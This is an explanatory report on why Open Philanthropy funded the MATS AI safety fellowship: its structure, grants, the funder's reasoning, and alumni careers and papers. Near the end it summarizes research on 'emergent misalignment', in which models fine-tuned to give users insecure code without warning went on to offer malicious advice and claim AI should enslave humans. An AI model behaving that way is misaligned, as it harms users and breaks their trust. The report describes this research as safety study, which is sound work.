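# Why Open Philanthropy funded MATS and what MATS alumni went on to do

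## What MATS is and what Open Philanthropy paid for

MATS is a research fellowship, run by a nonprofit of the same name, for people who want to work on AI safety. Participants spend 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, or London, working full-time on a research project under an established researcher, called a mentor. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people took part between the first cohort in late 2021 and September 2026.

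AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. One central worry is misalignment, the possibility that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process", in the words of Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). Much of the work is technical. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn how it arrives at its answers. Others design ways to use a model safely even if it is untrustworthy, or build tests for dangerous abilities. The field also includes security specialists, who protect the computers AI runs on, and people who study regulation.

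Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, has provided most of the money for MATS. Its own funds come mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It funds work on global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and what it calls global catastrophic risks. In late 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by another of its grantees, uses both names.

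### How the fellowship works

Applicants start with a general form, which takes an hour or two, and choose one or more broad research areas, which MATS calls tracks. There are now seven, listed in MATS's *Summer 2025*: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and a track for people who want to found organizations or build the field. Applicants don't need experience in AI safety. In its call for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS said it wanted technical researchers who had never done machine learning, provided they could show strong reasoning, and policy people from fields such as national security and nuclear policy.

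Applicants who pass the first stage apply to streams, each of which is a research agenda led by one or more mentors. They may apply to as many streams as they like within the tracks that advanced them. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors, and the comparison is fair because applicants have to convince a particular mentor more than MATS as a whole. Depending on the stream, the application may include an interview, a coding assessment, a work test or a writing sample. MATS also sends referees a questionnaire and forbids applicants to use language models on any part of the application unless a test explicitly allows them.

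Mentors also have to apply. For summer 2025, 115 prospective mentors applied and 57 took part, mentoring 98 fellows in total.

MATS requires fellows to work 40 hours a week during the program. They can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, though the amount of contact varies a good deal between mentors. An hour is little supervision for someone new to a field, so a research manager on MATS's staff also meets most fellows and mentors every week, helps narrow the project to something feasible, and steps in when the work gets stuck. MATS also arranges workshops on research skills and seminars on safety and governance.

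Halfway through the program, fellows submit a research plan. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on the field, plans in summer 2023 had to include a threat model (how AI might cause the harm in question), a theory of change (how the research would help prevent it), and a concrete schedule. At the end, fellows present their results at a symposium.

The posters at the winter 2026 symposium give a fair idea of what they work on. MATS (2026) sorted them into 17 on interpretability, 13 on the oversight and control of AI systems, 8 on governance and strategy, 6 each on evaluations and on the theory of agency, and 4 on security. Several teams asked whether the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers reliably shows what the model is doing. Another group checked whether frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, were following the European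 Union's code of practice for AI.

Fellows can apply for an extension, which begins about two weeks after the main program ends. It provides another 6 to 12 months of funded research with continued mentoring, in Berkeley, in London or remotely. MATS reports accepting roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts, though the share of all fellows who stay on may be lower. The extension lasts at least twice as long as the 10-to-12-week main program, so fellows who stay do most of their MATS research during the extension, and the main program serves partly as a trial period.

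MATS pays each fellow a stipend of $1,250 a week and provides another $2,000 a week for the computing power needed to run experiments on AI models. Over a 12-week program, that comes to $15,000 in stipend and $24,000 for computing. MATS also provides office space, lunches and dinners, as well as housing for fellows in Berkeley and a housing allowance for those in London.

### From a student program to three cohorts a year

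The first version was much more modest. Open Philanthropy described it as a two-month program in which students would research alignment problems under a mentor. It was a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, so people called it SERI MATS. MATS first stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars and later for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. Ryan Kidd, the co-founder and chief executive, now gives the name as Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. Participants used to be called "scholars" and are now called "fellows".

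According to the Longterm Wiki, 461 people applied for the summer 2023 cohort, which had 60 places and 15 mentors. The extension also grew, from 26 scholars to 36 in spring 2024, according to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows, and the winter 2026 cohort had 87. Most of these numbers come from MATS itself, but headcounts are unlikely to be badly wrong.

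MATS still ran twice a year in 2025. Around the end of that year, Kidd put the number of alumni at 446 and laid out plans for 2026 that included summer and winter cohorts of 120 each, a third cohort in the autumn, and a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers. He put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The winter cohort fell well short of 120. The autumn cohort went ahead, from September 28 to December 4, 2026, and MATS describes it as part of a lasting move to three fellowships a year.

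### The grants

Open Philanthropy has supported MATS since its first cohort. It says it "recommends" grants, and the money comes from Good Ventures or from a charitable fund that holds money on the donors' behalf. The table lists the awards for MATS from November 2021 to 2025. Several of them combine two or three smaller grants.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $195,000 | First cohort |
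| April 2022 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,008,127 | Second cohort |
| October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | MATS in London |
| November 2022 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $2,047,268 | Third cohort |
| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | London extension of the third cohort |
| June 2023 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $428,942 | Fourth cohort |
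| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort |
| November 2023 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $2,641,368 | MATS program |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 cohort |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts |
| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension for up to 10 mentors and scholars |
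| December 2024 | MATS Research | $660,000 | Research expenses, winter 2024–25 cohort |
| 2025 | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | Research projects, winter 2024–25 cohort |
| May 2025 | MATS Research | $23,648,000 | MATS program, over two years |
| Total | | $43,637,311 | |

The last award makes up a little over half of the total. Open Philanthropy's funding grew in three and a half years from $195,000 for a single cohort to almost $12 million a year. Open Philanthropy recorded some of these grants under its program on risks from advanced AI and others under capacity building, its term for bringing people into a field and training them.

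About $13.6 million of the total, just under a third, went to organizations other than MATS, mostly for legal reasons. MATS did not operate as an independent charity until 2024. Before that, MATS's *Financial Transparency* explains, its fiscal sponsor was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that accepts and handles donations for a project with no charitable status of its own. BERI was an obvious choice for a program that had started at Stanford, because it exists to give free services and support to university groups working on existential risk, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

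The other two recipients were partners in running the program. Conjecture, an AI company in London, received the money for the London side, including the extension described in Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023). AI Safety Support, a nonprofit, worked on MATS first with SERI and then with BERI. Open Philanthropy tended to fund it and BERI in the same month for the same cohort, and mentioned the companion grant when announcing BERI's share for the fourth cohort. The published descriptions don't make clear which of the two covered which costs. AI Safety Support kept receiving grants for a while after MATS became independent. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) describes the last of these, from October 2024.

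Two pairs of entries look as if they might count the same money twice. The awards of May and June 2024 are separate grants, totaling $5.8 million, although they have the same title and cover the same two cohorts. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) list different recipients and amounts, and MATS lists two payments in 2024 that add up exactly to the June award.

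It is harder to tell whether the second pair of figures overlaps. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* (2024) describes the $660,000 grant of December 2024 in nearly the same words that Open Philanthropy used for the $2,321,550 grant of 2025. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists the 2025 grant among its related grants. The 2025 grant was probably in addition to the earlier one. If it included the earlier one, the total would drop only slightly, to about $43.0 million.

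A larger uncertainty is that the table may be missing grants, which would make the total too low. MATS publishes a list of the donations it has received since it became independent, in which it uses the name Coefficient Giving even for gifts from 2024. The list shows a payment of $11,823,980 in July 2025, which fits the large award of May 2025 because it is $20 less than half of it. But MATS also received three other payments from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving that year, worth $8,187,730 together, and the only other 2025 grant in the table is for $2,321,550. The remaining $5.9 million or so may be an early instalment of the second half of the May award, or it may come from grants missing from the table, in which case Open Philanthropy's commitment to MATS would be closer to $49.5 million. MATS lists no cash gifts for 2026 so far.

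### The other funders

Kidd's description of MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" if anything understates its support. Of the roughly $20.9 million in cash that MATS lists for 2025, about $20.0 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. The listed share for 2024 is lower, at about 65% of $6.2 million, but another $1.5 million that year came from BERI. Much of that was probably Open Philanthropy's money too, since BERI had received $2.6 million for MATS the previous November.

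The largest gift from anyone else was $584,000 in December 2024 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $289,000 in 2025. Smaller sums came from the Foresight Institute ($70,000), the Cooperative AI Foundation ($68,294) and the funding platform Manifund (under $20,000 over the two years). Vanguard Charitable and Schwab Charitable, which pass on gifts from individual donors' accounts, also gave smaller sums.

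AI companies have contributed computing credits and access to their models. MATS values these gifts at $35,000 from Anthropic (late 2024), $100,000 from Google (November 2025) and $120,000 from OpenAI (March 2026). It also lists research grants from Thinking Machines but gives no value for them. These amounts are small compared with Open Philanthropy's funding, but researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also serve as mentors, and all three companies have hired MATS alumni.

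## The funder's case for MATS

Open Philanthropy's grant pages for MATS are only a paragraph or two long. On the page for the June 2024 award, Open Philanthropy gives the amount, briefly describes the program, and names the grant's focus area. It does not explain why it chose MATS over other uses of the money or predict what the fellows would go on to do. Open Philanthropy said in its review of 2024 that its grantmakers record predictions about the main outcomes of the grants they approve, but none appear on the MATS pages.

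Open Philanthropy filed a grant for the third cohort under risks from advanced AI, but filed one for the fourth under building the community of people who work on catastrophic risks. This suggests that by then it was paying for MATS mainly as a source of such people. Its reasons have to be inferred from what its capacity-building staff have written about their work in general.

### Why pay for people

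The earliest full account is Claire Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022). Zabel led what later became the capacity-building team. The team had already changed its name at least once, according to Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session with its staff. It wanted more people to do "longtermist" work, which aims to protect the far future, mostly by preventing catastrophes. The team did much of its recruiting through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

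Zabel thought longtermist projects lacked suitable people more than money. Her team had committed about $17 million in 2019 and about $60 million in 2021, and she expected other donors to give more if they saw clearer gaps to fill. The team therefore began trying to save people's time, even where that meant spending more money for the same result. It also spent less time evaluating grants. Zabel reasoned that the team would learn much less from a fifth review of a grantee than from the first, and a survey and some unpublished analysis had suggested that earlier grants were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate. She thought she had probably asked grantees for too much information for too long, and she counted this among her mistakes.

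Zabel didn't mention MATS, but she listed projects that steer people into AI safety research among those on which her team might spend tens of millions of dollars more. She also said she would be a lot more pessimistic about much of the team's work if the community's growth didn't pick up within a year or two. Growth is a real but weak test of that work, because a community can grow quickly and still achieve little.

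In 2024 the team published a request for proposals on "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes civilization at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy invited projects that help new people start work on the risks, support people already doing such work, or contribute to public discussion. It gave MATS as one of three examples of training programs it had funded. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, the version on the site of the renamed funder, Coefficient Giving, still includes that example. The funding was mainly for building capacity rather than for research, but the team expected many grants to support both, as a grant to MATS plainly does.

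Almost any competent training program would meet these criteria, so they don't explain why MATS in particular later received $23.6 million in a single award. Open Philanthropy even wrote that it had already funded a number of programs in technical alignment and that other subjects, such as information security and the governance of computing power, might be relatively neglected. That is a weaker reason not to fund MATS than it once was, because MATS now has tracks in security and policy.

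In the funder's view, the shortage of people has lasted. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that by early 2025 a lack of funding and talent was holding back technical safety research more than a lack of useful research directions. The funder's spending on that research then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. More research requires more researchers, which strengthens the case for training people. But if money is also scarce, spending freely to save time is harder to justify.

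### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) makes the most explicit argument. Bergal works on the capacity-building team, which has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025, but wrote the post as a personal view. It mainly urges readers to take up this kind of work, so it defends grants like the one to MATS only indirectly.

Bergal asks the reader to imagine spending a little time either on direct work, such as safety research, or on persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career. Persuading the friend nearly doubles the reader's lifetime contribution, which people in the field call the multiplier effect. It requires that changing someone's career takes little time and that the recruit is about as good as the recruiter. Bergal adds that the value of the work the recruiter gives up matters too.

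An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these conditions. Suppose a researcher has 30 years of work ahead, each worth one unit, and gives up one year to recruit someone who would also work for 30 years.

| What the researcher does with the year | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Ordinary research | 30 |
| Recruits an equally good researcher | 29 + 30 = 59 |
| Has a one-in-ten chance of recruiting an equally good researcher | 29 + 3 = 32 |
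| Recruits somebody one-fifth as productive | 29 + 6 = 35 |
| Has a one-in-ten chance of recruiting somebody one-fifth as productive | 29 + 0.6 = 29.6 |
| Recruits an equally good researcher who would have started six months later anyway | 29 + 0.5 = 29.5 |

The argument is attractive because it holds even if recruiters often fail. Recruiting is still better than sticking to research for someone who fails nine times out of ten, or for someone who finds only mediocre people. It is slightly worse for someone with both problems.

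The last row is more troubling because the recruiter has found somebody excellent without having a large counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The six-month figure comes from Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving. She told Bergal that having people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety brought the change forward by perhaps that much.

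Assuming 30 years is also generous if AI will soon do the research itself. If only five years remain and the recruit starts in the second year, a one-in-ten chance of success gives 4.4 units, compared with 5 for ordinary research. Bergal replies that people often start doing useful work less than a year after getting involved, so most capacity building still looks very good even if time is short.

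MATS can take as little as an hour of a mentor's time per fellow each week, though it also needs a few dozen full-time staff. Its fellows are probably capable, since Coefficient Giving puts the admission rate at 4 to 7%. But this selectivity also makes the program's counterfactual effect harder to judge, because someone who wants to work on AI safety and beats more than a dozen other applicants for a place might well have entered the field without MATS.

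A funder also has to compare training with paying for more research. Bergal admits to having no rigorous method for this, but has worked on both. In 2021 Bergal split the week between technical safety grants and capacity building, then moved to capacity building full-time, partly because it seemed to achieve several times as much, maybe ten times. Bergal thinks the gap has changed since, because opportunities in technical research look significantly better now, but still considers capacity building "massively underrated".

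### The surveys of 2020 and 2023

The main evidence that careers are easy to influence comes from two surveys the team ran. In autumn 2020, it sent the first to people who did or wanted to do longtermist work and whose careers its staff or advisers expected to be especially valuable. Open Philanthropy received 217 replies to 242 invitations, a high rate for a questionnaire that took around three hours, even with a $200 honorarium. Advisers then helped weight respondents by the expected value of their careers, so the most promising people's answers counted for more in many of the results. Some of the advisers who suggested people to invite worked at organizations the survey asked about.

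According to Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the credit was spread much more evenly than if a handful of efforts had mattered over 100 times more than the rest, which the team had thought plausible. Career advisers, university groups and the works of a few philosophers all did well. When respondents described their few largest influences, they gave about 40% of the credit to organizations and 30% to direct contact with particular people. That is mildly encouraging for a program built around weekly meetings with a mentor. But Rose thought most of the effects dated from 2015 to 2018, and MATS didn't exist until late 2021.

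Rose also warned that the survey mostly recorded success stories. It could show that many people in the field had help from a program, but not how many others had the same help and ended up outside the field. A funder needs both numbers to work out what it pays for each changed career.

The second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff of safety and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them, without suggesting answers, to list the four most important influences on their career path. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one program or organization the team was funding. University groups came first with 82 mentions, followed by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours with 66 and effective altruism conferences with 38. SERI MATS, as people still called it, got six, or about 2%.

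Bergal acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through capacity-building organizations that had influenced some of them, and that respondents may have had the funder's grantees in mind because the funder was asking the questions. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data. The 60% figure is probably too high for the whole field, although even half that would be a lot.

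The survey is weak evidence for or against MATS. Six mentions are too few to support a conclusion. The popular answers were mostly things that introduce people to a subject, often at university, and their success doesn't show that a research fellowship has the same effect on people who are already interested.

The survey figures may also understate MATS's influence. The survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when few people could have named MATS. Its first cohort had five fellows, and Open Philanthropy didn't make its grants for the third until November 2022. Influences also take time to appear in such data. Rose put the delay at two to four years in the 2020 survey, counting from when people first heard of effective altruism to when advisers were ready to recommend them. Six mentions is respectable for such a young, small program, and about the same as the seven for the machine-learning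 bootcamps run by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization.

### Evidence about MATS itself

Bergal also asked nine people how they came to do work that Bergal considers valuable, and warns that the selection is partly cherry-picked. Three of them had been through MATS. Marius Hobbhahn credits it with making his company, Apollo Research, possible. Adam Kaufman, who did MATS at Redwood and stayed on, said an internship there was necessary for his job, but also credits a student group at Harvard and a conversation in a hot tub. Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, ranked seven influences on his career by importance, with the MATS reading group fifth and the research phase seventh.

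These accounts fit Bergal's broader view that programs and events work by putting newcomers in touch with experienced people, ideally one-on-one. Bergal thinks a program or event can do this without being exceptionally good, whereas most books and videos reach almost nobody. If that's right, there is reason to expect a larger MATS to keep working even if its quality slips somewhat.

The funder's public praise for MATS is mostly about visible results. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy listed mentorship programs among the year's highlights and noted that MATS trained more than 100 people a year and that a recent graduate had won a best-paper award. In the letter for 2025, Coefficient Giving used MATS as its first example of how the benefits of early bets compound, and repeated MATS's own figure for the share of alumni working in AI safety. Zabel had worried about this kind of evidence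 in 2022, fearing that her team would come to favor grants with impressive numbers and prestigious names over more targeted help for exceptional people.

Berger also disclosed in a footnote to the letter that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. She started seven months after the large award of May 2025, so her job can't have influenced it, but the award covers two years and Coefficient Giving will have to decide whether to renew it. Berger dates the first grant, of $250,000, to 2019, which is probably a mistake because the first cohort and the earliest known award both came two years later.

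### What people outside the team think

At the end of the post, Bergal quotes four people who know capacity building well but don't do it as their main job. Two of them, Julian Hazell and Trevor Levin, are colleagues at Coefficient Giving, and both agree with Bergal. The opinions of the other two, who run research at Redwood, are worth more.

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. Redwood employs its own researchers, while MATS trains people who mostly go on to work elsewhere. Shlegeris said it was very unclear which approach had done better, but that MATS looked "at the very least competitive" and had helped produce a huge amount of research he was glad to have. He added that any rule of thumb that would have led people not to work on MATS in its early days had turned out badly wrong.

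The head of an organization rarely concedes that the alternative may have worked as well as his own. But Shlegeris isn't a neutral judge. He mentors for MATS, according to its profile of him, *Buck Shlegeris*, and Redwood has hired at least one MATS fellow. He was less enthusiastic about Bergal's larger claim that many of the people safety organizations are now hiring could found or help lead a capacity-building organization and would achieve more that way. He didn't know how many of them were capable of it.

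Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed with Bergal that the field does too little capacity building, but wanted more of it done by people who also do research. Zabel had similarly argued in 2022 that recruiters who don't understand a subject explain it clumsily and can put good people off. MATS fits this advice better than most programs because its mentors are researchers.

### Possible harms

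Bergal thinks capacity building can do damage in three ways. Recruiters can put people off, misrepresent important ideas to a wide audience, or give influence to people who go on to make the field worse. Bergal cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruism donor who went to prison for fraud, as an example of the substantial harm that has come out of groups concerned with catastrophic risk. MATS is a small program for people who have chosen to apply, so it is unlikely to misinform or alienate the public. The risk of helping the wrong people is greater, because MATS gives its fellows skills, contacts and a credential they can take anywhere.

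Bergal calls these effects "real and material" but believes the good has probably outweighed them by a wide margin, and expects most projects run by thoughtful, well-informed people to be very positive on average. These views are based on an overall impression of what groups concerned with catastrophic risk have done over the years. Bergal gives no figures, leaves most counterarguments aside, and invites readers who disagree to talk in person. Bergal also advises skeptics to judge each program separately, since someone can reasonably distrust mass outreach and still want to fund a research fellowship.

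## Where MATS alumni work and what they published

Nearly all the public information about MATS alumni comes from MATS itself. The most detailed source is a survey of the first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. In early to mid-2024, 72 alumni (46%) replied. MATS published the results at length, including complaints.

### The 2024 survey

Of the 72 respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, meaning research on giving AI systems the right goals or on keeping them safe if they have the wrong ones. Another 29% were researching alignment independently, bringing the total to 78%, or 56 people.

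Both a researcher with a generous grant and someone living on savings between job applications could choose "independently". One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. If we count only people with a job or internship in the field, the share is about half.

The bigger problem is the people who didn't reply. If 72 people were 46% of alumni, there were about 157 in all, and about 85 of them are missing. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere between these limits:

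- If none of the missing alumni worked on alignment, it was 56 out of 157, or 36%.
- If all of them did, it was 141 out of 157, or 90%.

Neither extreme is plausible. But if the missing alumni were half as likely as the respondents to work on alignment, the share would be 57%, and nothing in the survey rules that out. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it, so the true figure was probably below 78%.

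Just over half of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% (at most 25 people) had accepted an offer. When describing how MATS contributed to their progress in these applications, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers recognize. Only 8% said it hadn't contributed.

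68% of them had also published alignment research during or after MATS. The bar for counting as a publication was low, though, since the most common kind was a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers.

According to MATS, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This probably means 78% of those who had published, since only 68% of the 72 respondents had published anything. That would be about 38 people, or just over half of the respondents. MATS doesn't say how many of them chose "possibly", the weaker answer. Fewer people reported a definite effect: 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said one to six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

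Among alumni, 72% said mentorship was a significant part of the program's value or the most valuable part, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. Almost a third would have attended without a stipend.

MATS also asked whether the program had made anything worse. Many respondents said no. One former machine-learning engineer thought staying in their old job would have been better for their engineering skills. Another respondent said that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken a lot of time away from research, and a third said that leaving for a while had slightly strained relations with their PhD supervisor. One person had moved into technical research because of MATS and was less than 70% sure this was good. The most critical respondent found the experience slightly negative overall, felt out of place in the AI safety community afterward and lost some interest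 in the field, but didn't put all the blame on MATS.

These complaints are fairly mild. However, MATS chose which ones to print, and alumni with worse experiences may not have replied at all.

### Five months after the spring 2024 extension

The results were less favorable when MATS followed one group more closely. About five months after the four-month spring 2024 extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the extension's 36 fellows. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three were unemployed. MATS called the unemployment a partial failure of how it prepared fellows to leave.

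Six of the 18 were independent researchers and four were doing PhDs. The number with jobs at safety organizations is less clear. The retrospective's summary gives 6%, or one person, while its main text gives about 17% at established organizations, or three people. Three is more likely, because the total then comes to 18 when one founder, one person building skills in industry and the three unemployed are included.

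The publication figures are also inconsistent. About 75% of the fellows published their results in some form. According to the summary, 57% of those fellows got a paper into a conference, which would be 43% of the whole group. But according to the main text, 57% of the whole group published a peer-reviewed paper. Either figure is good for people so new to research.

Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded, although one person took a technical job unrelated to safety at a lab. MATS reported that mentors of the winter cohort, from which this group came, had thought 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get a job offer from a lab's safety team. The mentors were judging ability, not whether labs had openings, and five months is a short time to find such a job. Joseph Bloom, who was in that winter cohort,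 now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests and studies advanced AI.

### From 80% to 75%

MATS has since published broader figures with much less detail. In autumn 2025 it said that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It again gave about 80% in its next call for applications, but didn't say which alumni it had counted. In September 2026 it put the figure at 75%, and elsewhere on its site it specifies that this covers alumni from before 2026.

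| Date | Alumni counted | Share in AI safety | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2024 | 72 survey respondents | 78% | not given | not given |
| Autumn 2025 | Finished before 2025 | 80% | 115+ | 5,200+ |
| Around January 2026 | Not specified | about 80% | 150+ | 7,400+ |
| September 2026 | Probably those from before 2026 | 75% | 220+ | 19,000+ |

The last three rows don't establish a decline, because the latest figure includes people who finished in 2025 and had less time to find work. MATS had 446 alumni around the end of 2025, including 98 from the summer 2025 cohort. As a rough calculation, if 80% of the other 348 and 57% of the summer cohort were in the field, the overall share would be 75% without any older alumni having left. Some may well have left, but MATS hasn't published the results by cohort that would settle it.

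Comparing the newer figures with the 2024 survey is even harder, because they explicitly include security work and MATS doesn't explain how it arrived at them or whom it left out. They may well be more complete, though. In 2024, MATS told a reader that it was looking up where every alumnus worked, which is usually public information. If the newer figures come from that research, non-response affects them much less.

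MATS itself describes its understanding of its impact as "still more qualitative than it should be" in *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job notice from September. It wants the new analyst to build a reliable record of what fellows go on to do and have people who know the field check samples of it.

### Where they went

MATS doesn't publish how many alumni work at each employer. The closest figure is its claim in autumn 2025 that more than 200 alumni were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". That total combines three frontier labs with a government institute, a think tank and several nonprofits, so readers can't tell whether the labs employ 20 of these people or 150.

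The table gives alumni's positions as MATS describes them on its site, except for Arthur Conmy's, which comes from his manager.

| Alumnus | Cohort | Position | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina Panickssery | Summer 2023 | Research scientist, Anthropic | November 2026 |
| Johannes Treutlein | Summer 2022 | Alignment stress-testing, Anthropic (since 2024) | November 2026 |
| Dan Valentine | Not given | Member of technical staff, Anthropic | September 2026 |
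| Joseph Bloom | Winter 2023–24 | Head of Model Transparency, UK AISI | November 2026 |
| Jay Bailey | Not given | Arcadia Impact, formerly UK AISI | September 2026 |
| Arthur Conmy | Not given | Leads an applied interpretability team, Google DeepMind | August 2025 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Winter 2022–23 | Chief executive, Apollo Research | November 2026 |
| Jesse Hoogland | Winter 2022–23 | Executive director, Timaeus | November 2026 |

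The dates show when the descriptions were online, and some of the descriptions may be out of date. In one profile still online in November 2026, MATS calls Apollo Research "new". In another, it describes a fellow as an undergraduate who will continue his research "into the fall".

Evan Hubinger mentored Panickssery, Treutlein, Hobbhahn and Hoogland, four of the eight people in the table. He and two of the four now work at Anthropic. Treutlein calls MATS a "matchmaker" that got him involved in Hubinger's projects, and he thinks getting involved would have been harder without it. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team.

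Conmy also works for his former mentor, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* (2025), Nanda counted seven former fellows doing interpretability research at frontier labs and two who lead research teams at UK AISI. That is an impressive share of the 50 junior researchers he had mentored in three years, but some of the people he recruits are already very good. By his own account, Conmy had several great interpretability papers before starting the program, and might well have got a similar job without it.

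Three alumni from the early cohorts told MATS that they worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. One was at a startup incubator and described the work as boosting AI safety startups. The other two were at Anthropic, one on the pretraining team and the other on "alignment and pretraining". Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text.

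MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked in capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one of 72. Two of the five people it originally counted weren't from the first four cohorts, and two others had replied after the cutoff. Adding back the two late replies would make the share 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would be misleading because several other alumni had also replied late. The share is small either way, but it is a poor guide to how many alumni work at frontier labs, because people on the labs' safety teams generally chose the alignment category.

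MATS reports that 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 had co-founded an AI safety or security startup that was still active. Two or three of these alumni may have founded the same startup, so there may be fewer startups than founders.

Founders differ in how much they credit MATS for their organizations. Hobbhahn credits it with making Apollo Research possible. He says co-founders have to know and trust each other, and at MATS they could see how others worked without committing to anything. This is a plausible account of how a fellowship could lead to a company nobody had planned. According to the reply about Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training, something like its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought it probably wouldn't have existed in any form without MATS.

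### Four papers

MATS's list of publications gives each paper's authors and marks which of them were fellows. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the best-known papers on the list, addresses a basic obstacle in interpretability, which is that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that models store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

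The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large set of components, only a few of which are active at a time. On automated tests, these components were easier to interpret than those found by other methods. They also let the researchers pinpoint more precisely what caused the model's behavior on a simple grammatical task.

MATS credits one of the five authors as a fellow, first author Hoagy Cunningham. The method became popular, but MATS can't take all the credit for its popularity, because researchers at Anthropic published a similar method within weeks. Bloom later wrote a software package for sparse autoencoders. Enthusiasm has since cooled somewhat. In 2025, Nanda still considered them useful, but warned applicants that it was easy to waste effort on them when something simpler would work as well or better.

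Panickssery's *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* is about changing a model's behavior while it runs. The basic technique is to record the model's internal activity on two contrasting texts, then add the difference back in later to push the model in one direction. Three MATS fellows and four others wrote an earlier paper that used single pairs such as "Love" and "Hate". Panickssery's version averages the difference over many pairs. According to MATS, Panickssery's paper came out of her fellowship and won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing.

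Open Philanthropy probably meant a different award when it mentioned a "best paper" award in its review of 2024. A likelier candidate is the one that Dan Valentine and his co-authors won at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year for a paper on debate between language models. They tested whether a judge who has less information than the models can find the right answer by following their debate.

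*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that extra training on insecure computer code can make language models behave badly on questions unrelated to code. The training examples showed an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The trained models gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, though not consistently. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

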